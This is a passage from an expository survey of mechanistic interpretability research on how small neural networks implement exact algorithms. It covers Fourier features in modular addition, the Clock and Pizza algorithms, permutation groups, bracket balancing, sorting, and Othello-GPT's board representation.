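Mathematicians and physicists soon explained why a network would learn Fourier features. In *Grokking modular arithmetic* (2023), Gromov analysed a simpler network without attention, whose neurons square their input. Squaring a sum multiplies its terms together, because $(x+y)^2$ contains $2xy$. If a neuron adds a wave in $a$ to a wave in $b$ and squares the result, it gets the product that the trigonometric identities require, plus some unwanted terms that other neurons can cancel. Gromov wrote down weights that solve the task this way, using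 every possible frequency.

Morwani and colleagues later proved that this solution has the largest possible margin, according to *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025). The margin is the gap between the right answer's score and the highest score of any wrong answer. The table for modulus 7 gives some idea of why the margin is so large. When all the frequencies are used, every wrong answer gets the same low score, so none comes close to the right answer.

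Other papers studied the delay. Mohamadi, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Why Do You Grok?*, proved that networks early in training, when they behave much like a simpler method with fixed features, can't generalise on modular addition unless they see a constant fraction of all the pairs. This limit no longer applies later in training. *The Geometry of Grokking* (2025) simulated a simplified version of training after memorisation and reproduced both the delay and the circles. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) described the finished network as a majority vote among frequencies, and the last stage of grokking as weight decay removing the frequencies the network doesn't need.

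None of these results predicted the algorithm. Gromov's paper discusses an earlier public write-up of the transformer analysis, and the other results came later, so the researchers already knew the answer when they chose what to prove and which simplifications to make. The proofs do show that the Fourier solution was not an accident of one training run, and the margin theorem would have been an impressive prediction if someone had published it in 2021.

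A theory built after the fact can still predict something new. Barez and colleagues cite an account of grokking as a competition between a memorising circuit and a more efficient general one. The researchers who proposed this account used it to predict that a network could also lose its ability to generalise, or generalise only partly, and then confirmed both. But those predictions were about how networks behave during training, not about the algorithm, which was already known.

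### The Pizza algorithm

Once researchers knew about the Fourier algorithm, they could expect it in other networks. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) named it the Clock and tested whether it was inevitable. They trained two networks on addition modulo 59. One was a standard transformer. In the other, they fixed the attention to give the two numbers equal weight, so the network could not use it to multiply. Both networks arranged the numbers in circles, but only the standard one used the Clock, while the other used a new algorithm.

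It takes the average of the two points, which lies somewhere inside the circle. If $\mathbf{E}_a$ and $\mathbf{E}_b$ are the points for $a$ and $b$, then

$$\frac{\mathbf{E}_a+\mathbf{E}_b}{2} = \cos\!\left(\frac{w_k(a-b)}{2}\right)\left(\cos\frac{w_k(a+b)}{2},\ \sin\frac{w_k(a+b)}{2}\right).$$

The part in the large brackets on the right depends only on the sum, at half the angle. The factor in front depends on the difference, and when this factor is negative, the average lands on the opposite side of the centre. All pairs with the same answer therefore lie on one line through the centre, and the regions around these lines look like slices of pizza.

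With modulus 7 and frequency 1, for example, the pairs (0, 1), (3, 5) and (2, 6) all have the answer 1. The average of (0, 1) is at 25.7°, 0.90 from the centre. The average of (3, 5) is directly opposite, at 205.7°, and 0.62 from the centre. The average of (2, 6) is at 25.7° again, but only 0.22 from the centre.

The network still has to double the angle and ignore which side of the centre the point is on. Taking an absolute value does the second job, and ReLU neurons can do this easily because $|x| = \mathrm{ReLU}(x) + \mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$. The resulting contribution to the logit is

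$$\left|\cos\!\left(\frac{w_k(a-b)}{2}\right)\right|\cos(w_k(a+b-c)).$$

The Clock has only the second factor, so the two algorithms should produce different logits. In the network with fixed attention, the Pizza formula explained about 99% of the variance in the logits from a single circle, and the Clock formula about 75%. Zhong and colleagues also measured how similarly a small change to each number's embedding affected the score. The effects should match in a network that starts by averaging the two embeddings. The similarity was 99% in the fixed-attention network and 33% in the standard transformer.

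The strongest test targeted the algorithm's weakness. If two numbers sit almost opposite each other on the circle, their average is close to the centre, so it is hard to tell which slice the average is in. When the researchers left the network with only one circle, its accuracy fell to 32.8%, and to zero at particular differences between the two numbers. The standard transformer's errors did not depend on the difference. Several circles help cover these gaps, and three brought accuracy back to 91.4%.

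The network also had three companion circles at twice the frequencies of the three main ones. Each companion contributes $-\cos(w_k(a-b))\cos(w_k(a+b-c))$, which is strongest where the corresponding main circle's contribution is weakest. With all six circles, the network answered every input correctly.

Zhong and colleagues then varied how much of the normal attention a network kept. Networks mostly used the Pizza algorithm below a certain level and the Clock algorithm above it, and this level was higher for wider networks. The expectation, reconstructed from the analysis by Nanda and colleagues, was right about the circles but wrong about the procedure, so the Pizza counts as a partial match.

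Many networks fitted neither description. Only 34% of the one-layer transformers that solved the task, and 6 to 12% of those with two to four layers, had embeddings that passed the researchers' test for circles. The embeddings of the rest formed lines or looping three-dimensional curves. Some of these curves resembled Lissajous figures, which are made by plotting waves of different frequencies against each other, so some of these networks may have used Fourier features without keeping each frequency separate. Zhong and colleagues left the algorithms of the networks without circles for later work, and this case is unresolved.

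### How the neurons double the angle

Zhong and colleagues confirmed that the MLP layer doubles the angle by running it on every input. Yip and colleagues worked out how it does so. Their explanation depends on what happens when a ReLU cuts off the negative half of a wave. The result contains a wave at twice the frequency:

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(\cos\theta) = \frac{1}{\pi} + \frac{1}{2}\cos\theta + \frac{2}{3\pi}\cos 2\theta + \dots$$

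Each neuron receives the half-angle wave with its own offset $\phi$, and its output weights have an offset of $2\phi$. If the offsets are spread evenly around the circle, adding up the neurons cancels everything except the double-frequency wave. With infinitely many neurons the sum would become an integral:

$$\int_{-\pi}^{\pi} \mathrm{ReLU}\!\left[\cos\!\left(\frac{w_k(a+b)}{2}+\phi\right)\right]\cos(w_k c+2\phi)\,d\phi = \frac{2}{3}\cos(w_k(a+b-c)).$$

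A real network has a limited number of neurons, and each supplies one rectangle in an approximation of the area under the curve. Yip and colleagues found that output offsets were almost exactly twice the input offsets ($R^2$ above 0.99) in the main network they studied, and they found the same pattern in 150 more transformers. They also used the integral to prove limits on the MLP layer's error without running the layer on every input pair, which is a harder test than fitting a formula to its outputs.

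They call the patterns that led them to the integral surprising. The earlier analyses did not cover how the neurons did this, so it counts as a separate case about implementation, in which the result did not match a stated expectation.

### One algorithm or several

Researchers had already described the Clock and Pizza algorithms and Gromov's solution, which uses every frequency. McCracken and colleagues argue that all three are versions of one algorithm, which they call the approximate Chinese Remainder Theorem.

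The exact theorem lets one identify a number from its remainders. For example, 10 is the only number below 91 that leaves remainder 3 after division by 7 and remainder 10 after division by 13. A prime such as 113 has no smaller factors to divide by, so networks can't use this method exactly. But a neuron tuned to one frequency still narrows the answer to a set of candidates. With modulus 7 and the answer 1, a neuron at frequency 1 can respond to sums of 0, 1 and 2. A neuron at frequency 2 can respond to 4, 1 and 5, which are neighbours when counting in steps of four, and one at frequency 3 can respond to 3, 1 and 6. Only 1 is in all three sets, so the neurons together identify the answer.

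McCracken and colleagues also asked how many frequencies a network needs. They proved that if it uses $m$ random frequencies with modulus $n$, and

$$m > \frac{2\ln n - 2\ln(2-2\rho)}{\ln(\pi/\delta) - 1},$$

then with probability at least $\rho$ the right answer beats every other by more than $\delta m$. For modulus 113, four random frequencies are enough to give it a lead of 0.4 at least half the time. The number needed grows only with the logarithm of the modulus. The researchers trained Clocks, Pizzas and networks without attention on a wide range of moduli, and logarithmic curves fitted the number of frequencies very well. The exception is a network with one hidden layer and no learned embeddings, which uses all the frequencies, as Gromov's solution does.

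The number of frequencies matched a stated prediction, though a fairly safe one, since earlier work had already found between three and eight frequencies in transformers. Whether there is just one algorithm depends on the level of description. Any neuron that follows a wave and then passes through a ReLU will respond to a set of neighbours in this sense, so the account applies broadly once one accepts that the neurons follow waves. But multiplying two points is still different from averaging them, and that difference determines which inputs a damaged network gets wrong.

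*A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) had proposed a different unification, in which the Fourier algorithm is a special case of a method for groups in general, including those where the order of the two inputs matters.

### Multiplication and the wrong set of waves

Furuta and colleagues reported in 2024 that networks trained on modular multiplication used all frequencies, with no small set of key ones. The networks therefore did not seem to use the Fourier algorithm, and multiplication appeared to require a different and messier procedure.

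*The Discrete-Log Clock* (Nguyen, 2026) showed that the researchers had been using the wrong waves. Logarithms turn multiplication into addition, and modular arithmetic has its own version of them. With modulus 7, the powers of 3 are 1, 3, 2, 6, 4 and 5, and then they repeat. The discrete logarithm of a number is its place in this list, counting from zero. The logarithms of 3 and 5 are 1 and 5, which add up to 6. The list has six entries, so 6 wraps around to 0. Entry 0 is 1, which matches the remainder when 3 × 5 = 15 is divided by 7.

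Nguyen trained a transformer like Nanda and colleagues' on multiplication modulo 113, leaving out zero. The embeddings had no key frequencies when the numbers were in ordinary order, but had four when Nguyen sorted the numbers by discrete logarithm. Sorting also raised the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if all frequencies are equally strong and near 1 if a few dominate, from 0.07 to 0.58. The number of neurons with more than 85% of their energy at a single frequency rose from 0 to 496 out of 512.

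The earlier researchers saw nothing because, by a classical result in number theory, every non-constant wave in the discrete logarithm is equally strong at all nonzero ordinary frequencies. Even a perfectly clean algorithm built from these waves therefore looks as spread out as possible in the ordinary basis.

Nguyen reasoned that a network that had learned the structure of multiplication should be periodic in the logarithms, and found that it was. This case counts as a match with a stated expectation about the quantities and their encoding. The evidence for the full procedure is weaker than it is for addition, because Nguyen examined weights and activations but reported no ablations. In follow-up runs, the same structure appeared with ten different primes, and in about 80% of runs with modulus 113.

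Researchers could also have predicted the discrete-log algorithm earlier, with some confidence, by combining the results on addition with published observations about multiplication. *Mechanistic Insights into Grokking from the Embedding Layer* (2025) had pointed out that, leaving out zero, multiplication modulo a prime $p$ is the same as addition modulo $p-1$ with the numbers renamed. The renaming makes no difference to a network with learned embeddings, because such a network starts with arbitrary symbols. *The Geometric Inductive Bias of Grokking* (2026) noted, three months before Nguyen's paper, that the same Fourier decomposition applies to multiplication. The earlier studies had the right general expectation and a network that fulfilled it, but they got a negative result because they measured in the wrong coordinates.

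### The same algorithm in other kinds of network

More recent studies have looked for the Fourier algorithm in new settings, usually guided by the original analysis. *Low Rank and Sparse Fourier Structure in Recurrent Networks* (2025) found it in a recurrent network, which reads its input one step at a time. Changing the weights at the relevant frequencies showed that the network's accuracy depended on those frequencies.

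*Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) trained networks on addition modulo 31 with several learning rules and found that they depended on a few leading frequencies. The study also applied a measure from Zhong and colleagues, which runs from 0 to 1 and is low when the right answer's logit depends on the difference between the inputs. Every network scored between 0.976 and 0.990, near the Clock end of the scale. These scores do not quite rule out the Pizza algorithm, because Yip and colleagues found that companion frequencies can make a Pizza network's logits look more like a Clock's.

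The setting least like the transformers so far is a diffusion model, which generates an image by starting with random noise and removing it. Kim, Park and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic*, let the letters A to W stand for the numbers 0 to 22. They gave the model pictures of two letters and trained it to draw the letter for their sum. The model grokked, as the transformers did. Its attention layer contained waves in each number separately, at frequencies 1, 3, 7 and 9. The next layer contained mostly products of one number's waves with the other's, with the signs and pairings that the trigonometric identities require.

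In all three studies, the results matched the researchers' stated expectations. Kim and colleagues say they chose modular addition because its known solutions gave them a reference to check against. These matches are less impressive than a correct guess about a new task, and the researchers used tools designed to find waves. *Topological Signatures of Grokking* (2026) uses a check that assumes less, measuring how prominent the loops in a network's embeddings are without choosing frequencies in advance. In an attention-free network trained on addition modulo 197, the prominence of the strongest loop rose from about 0.08 to about 0.3 when the network grokked.

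Kim and colleagues also trained their model with 256 different pictures of each letter. It then worked in two phases, first choosing which letter to draw and then refining how it looked. To test this, they put a wrong letter in the answer slot, blurred it with varying amounts of noise, and checked whether the model could still correct it. The model stopped being able to correct the letter close to the point where the waves inside the network became less distinct ($R^2 = 0.84$). The Fourier algorithm describes only the first phase and gave the researchers no reason to expect the second.

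## Other exact tasks in small networks: groups, brackets, sorting and digits

Many tasks besides modular addition have exact answers, and most of them have a textbook method. This makes it easy to say what a specialist would have expected a network to do and to measure how far the network departs from it. The task closest to modular addition is combining permutations. Three teams have each explained differently how the same kind of network does this.

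### Combining permutations

Shuffling a row of five cards twice has the same effect as some single shuffle. There are 120 possible shuffles. The network receives two of them as arbitrary symbols and has to output the one that equals their combination.

Shuffles form a group, which is a set of operations that one can combine and undo without leaving the set. Addition modulo 113 also forms a group, but unlike addition, combining two shuffles in a different order usually gives a different result.

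A representation of a group assigns a matrix to each operation, so that multiplying two matrices gives the matrix of the combined operation. With three cards, imagine one card at each corner of an equilateral triangle. The six shuffles then become movements of the triangle. Doing nothing leaves it alone, two shuffles turn it by 120° or 240°, and the three swaps flip it over. Each movement is a 2×2 matrix, for example

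$$\rho(\text{turn by }120^\circ)=\begin{pmatrix}\cos 120^\circ & -\sin 120^\circ\\ \sin 120^\circ & \cos 120^\circ\end{pmatrix}.$$

The sum of the entries on a matrix's diagonal is its trace. It is 2 for doing nothing, −1 for the two turns and 0 for the flips. A large trace therefore identifies the shuffle that changes nothing, and this gives a way to recognise the right answer. If $c$ is the combination of $a$ and $b$, then doing $a$ and $b$ and undoing $c$ changes nothing, so the score

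$$\mathrm{tr}\big(\rho(a)\rho(b)\rho(c)^{-1}\big)=\mathrm{tr}\,\rho(abc^{-1})$$

is as high as it can be. For modular addition, $\rho(a)$ is a rotation by the angle $w_k a$, and the score becomes $2\cos(w_k(a+b-c))$, which is the Clock's formula. What looked like a frequency is a choice of representation.

*A Toy Model of Universality* proposed that networks use this method for every finite group, storing the matrices for $a$ and $b$ in the embeddings, multiplying them in the MLP layer and reading off the trace. The researchers tested the idea on a network with one hidden layer of 128 neurons, trained on 40% of all pairs of five-card shuffles.

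This group has six nontrivial irreducible representations, meaning ones that don't split into smaller parts. The network mainly used two of them. The sign representation assigns +1 to shuffles that take an even number of swaps and −1 to those that take an odd number. The standard representation assigns each shuffle a 4×4 matrix that rearranges the corners of a four-dimensional version of the triangle, with one corner for each card.

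The traces of these two representations explained 84.8% of the variance in the logits. The embeddings used 17 of a possible 120 independent directions, one for the sign and 16 for the entries of a 4×4 matrix. When the researchers removed the part of the neurons' activations that matched the standard matrix of the combined shuffle, the loss rose from about 0.000002 to 7.55, higher than the loss of about 4.8 from random guessing.

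The fit was weaker in the neurons that dealt with the standard representation, where the matrix of the combined shuffle accounted for only 11.3% of the variance and the matrices of the two separate inputs accounted for 77%. The researchers attributed this to the difficulty of multiplying with ReLUs. They worked out the multiplication in detail only for the sign, where it needs four neurons.

### Cosets and a second explanation

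Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, trained the same kind of network on the same task but reached a different conclusion. Their first clue was a histogram showing that the input one neuron received from each shuffle took only a few distinct values. Shuffles with the same value belonged together mathematically.

These sets of shuffles are cosets. With three cards, two shuffles leave the first card in place, namely doing nothing and swapping the other two. They form a subgroup, a smaller group inside the larger one. The other four shuffles split into two cosets of this subgroup, according to whether they move the first card to place 2 or place 3. Dividing the shuffles by which card ends up in a given place gives a different family of cosets.

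A typical neuron in the five-card network detects whether the two shuffles together move a card from place 1 to place 5. Suppose the first shuffle moves the card in place 1 to place $j$, and the second moves the card in place $k$ to place 5. The card gets from 1 to 5 exactly when $j=k$. In an example from Stander and colleagues, the neuron receives 4, 2, 0, −2 or −4 from the first shuffle as $j$ goes from 1 to 5, and −4, −2, 0, 2 or 4 from the second as $k$ does. The sum is $2(k-j)$, so the two inputs cancel exactly when $j=k$.

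A ReLU lets through only positive sums, so another neuron with the signs reversed covers the cases where $k$ is less than $j$. One of the two is active whenever the card does *not* get from 1 to 5. There are 25 such pairs of places, and knowing which have been ruled out is enough to identify the combined shuffle, with no step that multiplies matrices.

In 128 five-card networks and 100 six-card networks, over 99.2% of the neurons varied less within the cosets of some subgroup than overall. Removing the others left accuracy unchanged in 126 of the 128 five-card networks. Stander and colleagues also replaced the ReLU with an absolute value, which should help if all that matters is whether the inputs cancel. The average loss fell from about $2\times10^{-6}$ to $4\times10^{-13}$. They point out that the matrix account gave no reason to expect this improvement.

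Cosets could also explain most of the earlier evidence. A network that counts the cosets shared by the right answer and a candidate will produce logits that correlate with the traces, even if it never computes a matrix.

### What separated the explanations

Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, found structure that both earlier teams had missed. In the standard representation, each shuffle moves the five corners of the four-dimensional figure in the same way that it moves the cards. Each neuron works with a pair of these corners, $\mathbf{u}$ and $\mathbf{u}'$, and all the neurons in a circuit share a fixed vector $\mathbf{v}$. Their combined contribution to the logits is

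$$-\sum_{\mathbf{u},\mathbf{u}'}\mathbf{u}^\top\rho(a^{-1}cb^{-1})\,\mathbf{u}'\;\mathrm{ReLU}\big[\mathbf{v}^\top(\mathbf{u}-\mathbf{u}')\big].$$

If $c$ is the right answer, the matrix in the middle changes nothing, and the product $\mathbf{u}^\top\mathbf{u}'$ is largest when both corners are the same. But the ReLU is zero for those pairs, so the largest products don't contribute. For a wrong answer, the matrix maps some corners to others, so large products do contribute, and the minus sign turns them into a penalty.

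Both earlier teams had therefore described the neurons correctly. A neuron of this kind is a combination of entries from one representation's matrices, and its output also depends only on where a shuffle sends one corner, so it is constant on cosets. Neither team had explained how the neurons work together.

To compare the explanations, Wu and colleagues turned them into proofs of accuracy. A program used each explanation to build an idealised network, then calculated how far the real network could deviate from it and how many answers must still be right. A better explanation guarantees higher accuracy with less computation. Across 100 five-card networks, the coset explanation never guaranteed accuracy above 0%. The new one guaranteed at least 95% for 45 of the networks, in about a third of the time it takes to try every input.

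A guarantee of 0% does not refute the coset account, since the program's assumptions may have been needlessly pessimistic. The interventions were also weak evidence, because Wu and colleagues repeated them on a network for which the coset account could not be right and got results in the same direction.

*A Toy Model of Universality* expected networks to use representations of at most four dimensions and to show no preference between the two four-dimensional ones. Instead, networks often learned five-dimensional representations and clearly preferred one of the four-dimensional ones. The new account also explains this preference. According to Wu and colleagues, the smallest complete circuit for the preferred representation takes 25 neurons, compared with 100 for the other.

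The representation idea seems to have come before the experiments. The researchers thank Sam Marks for the core of the algorithm and say that a conversation with Marks and Joe Benton sparked the project. The idea therefore counts as a stated expectation, and it was partly matched. It was right about the encoding, because each neuron does keep to one representation, but wrong about the procedure, at least in the form of a general matrix multiplication. Stander and colleagues write that the circuits they found surprised them. Wu and colleagues don't claim to understand the computation in roughly half of the networks, so those remain unresolved.

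The result looks more predictable in hindsight. *Can small transformers learn the language of Coxeter groups?* (2026) describes the solution in this line of work as already well known. The mathematics was well known, but the researchers who proposed the algorithm in 2023 knew of no earlier description of it. A theoretical paper, *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (2026), has since followed. Even so, *Math for AI safety* (2026) notes that researchers still discover which representations a given network uses only after training, and that these change with the random starting weights.

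### Parity and brackets

Some networks learn the textbook method. van Rossem and Saxe (2025), in *Algorithm Development in Neural Networks*, trained a recurrent network to read zeros and ones and report whether the number of ones so far was odd. The textbook solution is a machine with two states, "even" and "odd", that switches whenever it reads a one. The network was trained only on sequences of up to ten symbols, but it answered correctly for sequences of 10,000.

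The researchers treated each distinct pattern of activations as a state and tracked how these states changed during training. The network first built a branching tree with a separate state for every sequence. States then merged until a finite number were left, and at that point the network generalised to sequences of any length. In each of the 103,460 pairs of sequences whose states merged, both sequences required the same outputs whatever came next.

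Sequences merge because the output changes smoothly with the activations. If one sequence already gets the right answer, moving a similar sequence's activations towards those of the first quickly reduces the error. Some short sequences never merged, so the final machine had more than two states, but the extra ones were redundant. This report counts the case as a match with a reconstructed expectation, since researchers had been extracting such machines from recurrent networks for decades.

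A string can have equal numbers of opening and closing brackets and still be unbalanced. In "())(", for example, the last bracket is never closed. A simple way to check for balance is to read the string from right to left, adding one for each closing bracket and subtracting one for each opening bracket. The string is balanced if the count ends at zero and never drops below it.

Researchers at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, reverse-engineered a three-layer transformer that classifies strings of up to 40 brackets. They concluded that it carries out both of these tests, with some changes. One attention head attends to everything to the right of each position and records the proportion of brackets that are opening ones, instead of a running count. An attention head's weights sum to one, so it naturally computes averages. Two heads in later layers then pass on the result of the equal-numbers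 test, and another checks that no position fails the other test.

The team tested this explanation with causal scrubbing. On their scale, the intact network scores 100% and the network with its outputs shuffled among the inputs scores 0%. The basic claim about the three later heads scored 88%. The researchers had also noticed that one of the heads responded to strings starting with a closing bracket, which can never be balanced. Adding this to the explanation raised the score to 93%. Without that observation, they might have accepted 88% as good enough, because the test they first assumed usually gives the same result as the one the network uses.

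The score fell to 72% when the explanation also specified how the heads got their information, and even that makes the explanation look better than it was. The loss was 1.22, whereas a program that ignored the string and always gave a 26% chance of "balanced", the actual share of balanced strings, would have had a loss of about 0.57. The researchers later agreed that they should have reported this comparison, but replied that the altered network was still informative, though much too confident. It classified 82% of strings correctly, compared with 74% for always answering "unbalanced".

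They call the two-test method natural and say that language models write similar code when asked to balance brackets. If we reconstruct the expectation from this, the network's algorithm partly matched it. The two tests were foreseeable, but the proportions and the separate check of the first bracket were not. The details are still incomplete.

### Two ways to sort

Sorting has many textbook algorithms, but fewer suit a transformer that writes its answer one number at a time. At each step it must find the smallest number in the list that is larger than the one it has just written. In *Transformers Learn Two Competing Sorting Algorithms, and Only One Length-Generalizes*, Gatmiry, Henry and colleagues (2026) found two ways of doing this in networks that differed only in their starting weights.

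Researchers trained two-layer transformers, with one attention head per layer, to sort 16 different numbers. All the networks they compared did this perfectly, but removing the second attention layer left accuracy at 100% in some networks and reduced it to almost zero in the others.

In the networks that don't need the second layer, the attention head picks out several numbers slightly larger than the current one. The researchers think the MLP layers then select from these candidates. This works for typical lists of 16 but fails on a run of consecutive integers, where the candidates are close together. Longer lists contain more close neighbours, so these networks make more mistakes as the lists grow.

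In the other networks, both layers help select the next number. At typical gaps between neighbouring numbers, the first head attends most to the correct number about 86% of the time, and the second about 99.5%. The first head appears to set an upper limit that narrows the second head's search. When the researchers forced the first head to attend to a different number, the second head's choice usually stayed between the current number and that limit. This pattern did not hold for very small gaps, where the first layer often selects the number alone. These networks sorted much longer lists almost perfectly.

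Gatmiry and colleagues found that the more complex solution generalised better for sorting, which they contrast with the common intuition that simpler solutions generalise better. For finding the smallest number in a list, the simpler solution did generalise better.

A specialist would have expected the network to pick the next larger number repeatedly, especially since earlier researchers had shown that one layer could learn to sort. The upper limit and the split between two solutions were less foreseeable, so the case is partly matched on a reconstructed expectation. Urdshals and Urdshals (2025), in *Structure Development in List-Sorting Transformers*, found another division of labour in a network with one layer and no MLP. Some attention heads each handled a different range of numbers, while others suppressed copying. This case is also partly matched, because the task was familiar but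 the division of labour among the heads was not.

### Digits in other bases

Darade and Thorat (2026), in *Represented Is Not Computed*, trained ten-layer transformers to find a digit of a number $N$ in base $B$, where $D$ gives the digit's position counting from zero on the right. The formula is

$$\left\lfloor N/B^D\right\rfloor \bmod B.$$

For instance, dividing 255 by 10 and dropping the fraction gives 25, and the remainder after dividing 25 by 10 is 5, the tens digit. The researchers used numbers below 1,000 and bases from 2 to 30. Three networks averaged 99.83% accuracy on combinations of number and base held out of training.

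Linear probes found all the intermediate results. At the position where the network reads $D$, a probe recovered $B^D$ almost perfectly and $N/B^D$ with an $R^2$ of 0.96. The final answer appeared late, at the positions where the network writes its output, which matches the order in which a person would carry out the steps. A linear formula applied directly to $N$, $B$ and $D$ did much worse, with an $R^2$ of 0.50 for $N/B^D$.

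But the probes also recovered much of this from networks with random weights, before any training. Darade and Thorat therefore tested what the output positions read from the position of $D$. Using activation patching, they replaced what the output positions read there with what they would have read in another problem. If the network passed on the quotient, changing $N$, $B$ or $D$ in the other problem should affect the answer. Changing $N$ or $B$ had no effect, while changing $D$ switched the answer to that of the other problem 99.84% of the time.

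The position of $D$ thus contains the quotient but passes on only $D$. A search for the most important attention links gave a similar result. The networks still reached 93.4% accuracy with about a fifth of the links, which carried $N$, $B$ and $D$ to the output mostly separately.

This rules out the most obvious version of the step-by-step account, in which the network computes the quotient before it starts to write. The output positions could still compute a quotient themselves once all three numbers arrive. Nobody has yet worked out how they combine the numbers, so the case is unresolved, although the probes alone would have suggested a clear match with the textbook method.

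### Several explanations for one network

The dispute over shuffles raises the question of whether a network has just one correct explanation. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) studied this in networks that computed simple logical functions and were so small that the researchers could list every candidate explanation. In every case, the usual tests accepted more than one explanation, a problem known as non-identifiability.

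A network that outputs 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1 could compute this in different ways. It could check whether at least one input is 1 and whether both are, then subtract the second result from the first. It could also check whether only the left input is 1 and whether only the right input is 1, then add the results. These two programs always give the same output but have different intermediate values, and a network with spare neurons may contain activations that match both.

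Méloux and colleagues found this kind of ambiguity at every stage. Different sets of components could reproduce a network's behaviour, and one set could have several interpretations. Several algorithms passed the causal tests on the same network, and a single algorithm could match different parts of the activations. If a researcher tests only the algorithm they have in mind and it passes, the result is therefore weaker evidence than it seems. It would be counted as a match even though an algorithm nobody thought of might also have passed.

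A network's algorithm is even harder to identify from only one part of the network. *Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods* (2023) studied transformers trained on balanced brackets of several types. Its theory predicts that a network can generalise well even if its attention is spread evenly over the string, so researchers may learn nothing about the algorithm from an attention pattern.

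Sometimes the ambiguity is in the training data instead. *Patterning* (2026) repeats an experiment in which the data left out every string like "())(", with equal numbers of opening and closing brackets in the wrong order. A network could then get every example right by counting brackets or by checking that they nest properly, and different networks learned different rules. Testing a network on the missing strings shows which rule it learned. For the shuffling networks, new inputs could not have settled the question, because the researchers could already run all 14,400 pairs. Settling it required an explanation of how the neurons combine.

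### Shared cores

*Transformers Converge to Invariant Algorithmic Cores* (Schiffman, 2026) looks for what independently trained networks have in common, since many sets of weights may do the same job. The method finds a small set of directions along which a network's activations vary a lot and that strongly affect its output. These directions count as a core if the network still works with only them and drops to chance without them.

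The simplest test used a four-state process in which the chance of each next state depends only on the current one. Three transformers learned it with almost unrelated weights. Each had a three-dimensional core. The cores pointed in nearly perpendicular directions, but a change of coordinates turned one into another with a correlation of about 0.99. A linear rule fitted to the core's step-to-step changes in activation recovered the eigenvalues of the original process.

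This agreement is close to guaranteed. A network that keeps track of four states needs four distinct patterns of activations, and once their average is subtracted, those patterns span at most three dimensions. Almost any network that distinguishes the states would therefore show the same match. This case counts as a match with a reconstructed expectation, but only for the quantities, not the procedure.

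Modular addition is a harder test because the method makes no assumption about waves. In three networks trained on addition modulo 53, cores formed at the moment of grokking, and the fitted rule for adding 1 was a set of rotations. The networks shared this type of computation but used different rotation frequencies, just as the shuffling networks used different representations.

With longer training, the cores grew from about 15 dimensions to 50, and the networks came to use nearly all of the 26 possible frequencies. Schiffman calls this seemingly paradoxical, since weight decay is supposed to simplify a network. It happens because weight decay penalises the sum of the squared weights. If frequency $k$ has strength $\alpha_k$ and adds $\alpha_k\psi_k$ to the lead of the right answer, the penalty for a given lead is smallest when every $\alpha_k$ is proportional to $\psi_k$, which uses all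 the frequencies at once. When Schiffman switched weight decay off after grokking, the cores stayed small. This complicates the view that weight decay removes the frequencies a network doesn't need. Researchers expected the rotations by then but not the growth, so the case is partly matched.

Schiffman also applied the method to six language models, from the smallest GPT-2 to Qwen2.5 with 32 billion parameters. In each model, a single direction largely controlled whether the verb was singular or plural, and reversing it made the model use the wrong verb form. This encoding matches a reconstructed expectation, because researchers already thought that networks often store such properties as directions. The result does not show that the six models use the same method to work out whether the subject is singular or plural.

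## Game-playing networks: board states and planning

No textbook gives a short procedure for playing chess well, as textbooks do for adding or sorting. Researchers who study game-playing networks therefore start with looser expectations, such as that a network tracks the board or evaluates future moves before choosing one. Because the rules are exact, researchers can work out the true position or the best continuation and check whether the network's activations contain it.

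### The board inside Othello-GPT

Othello-GPT's only input is a list of the squares on which the players placed their discs. The list does not show that the squares form a grid, that there are two colours, or that players turn over a line of the opponent's discs by trapping it between two of their own. A move is legal only if it traps at least one disc. After training on 20 million random games, the network's top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% before training. A version trained without any games that opened with C5, one of the four possible first moves, still had an error rate of only 0.02%, so it could not have succeeded by memorising games.

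The team had a reason to expect the network to represent the board. In 2021 Toshniwal and colleagues trained a language model on lists of chess moves and concluded from its predictions that the model seemed to track the position of the pieces, but they did not examine its activations. *Emergent world representations* calls their work a major motivation.

To test whether Othello-GPT uses its internal representation of the board, the researchers adjusted its activations until their non-linear probe decoded a different colour for one disc. They then compared the network's predictions with the legal moves on the altered board. Over 1,000 positions, the adjustment reduced the average number of errors from 2.68 to 0.12. In another 1,000 cases, the average fell from 2.59 to 0.06 even though the altered board could never arise in a legal game, so the network could not have memorised the right moves.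 The finding that the network represents the board state therefore matched a stated expectation and has good causal evidence.

The result also holds for other networks. Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models on Othello, including LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5, and found the board layout in all of them. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (Singh, Wen and colleagues, 2025) cites an earlier study that found it even in a transformer with one layer and one attention head.

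### Black and white, or mine and theirs

It was harder to predict how the network encodes the board. The original linear probes had an error rate of 20.4%, close to that of a probe that detects empty squares but can't distinguish black from white. About 53% of squares are empty, so such a probe would classify those and half of the others correctly, for an accuracy of about 76%. When Nanda and colleagues trained their own linear probes for black, white and empty, accuracy levelled off at 75%.

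A small example shows why a linear probe cannot recover the colours. As before, $m$ is +1 for the mover's discs and −1 for the opponent's, and $p$ is +1 when black is to move and −1 when white is. Suppose the network encodes $m$ and $p$, and a linear probe gives each disc the score $vm + up$, where $v$ and $u$ can be any weights.

| Disc | Player to move | $m$ | $p$ | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
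| Black | Black | +1 | +1 | $v+u$ |
| Black | White | −1 | −1 | $-v-u$ |
| White | White | +1 | −1 | $v-u$ |
| White | Black | −1 | +1 | $-v+u$ |

The two scores for black discs average zero, as do the two for white discs, so no choice of weights can give every black disc a higher score than every white one. A probe for "mine" avoids this problem because it can give $p$ zero weight and use only $m$. Linear probes reached 99.6% accuracy with the labels "mine", "yours" and "empty".

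Nanda and colleagues could also edit the network's representation of the board by adding a probe's direction to the activations. This left an average of 0.10 errors, about as few as the original team's more complicated method left. Some attention heads attend only to the current player's earlier moves and others only to the opponent's, so the network's components divide the game in the same way.

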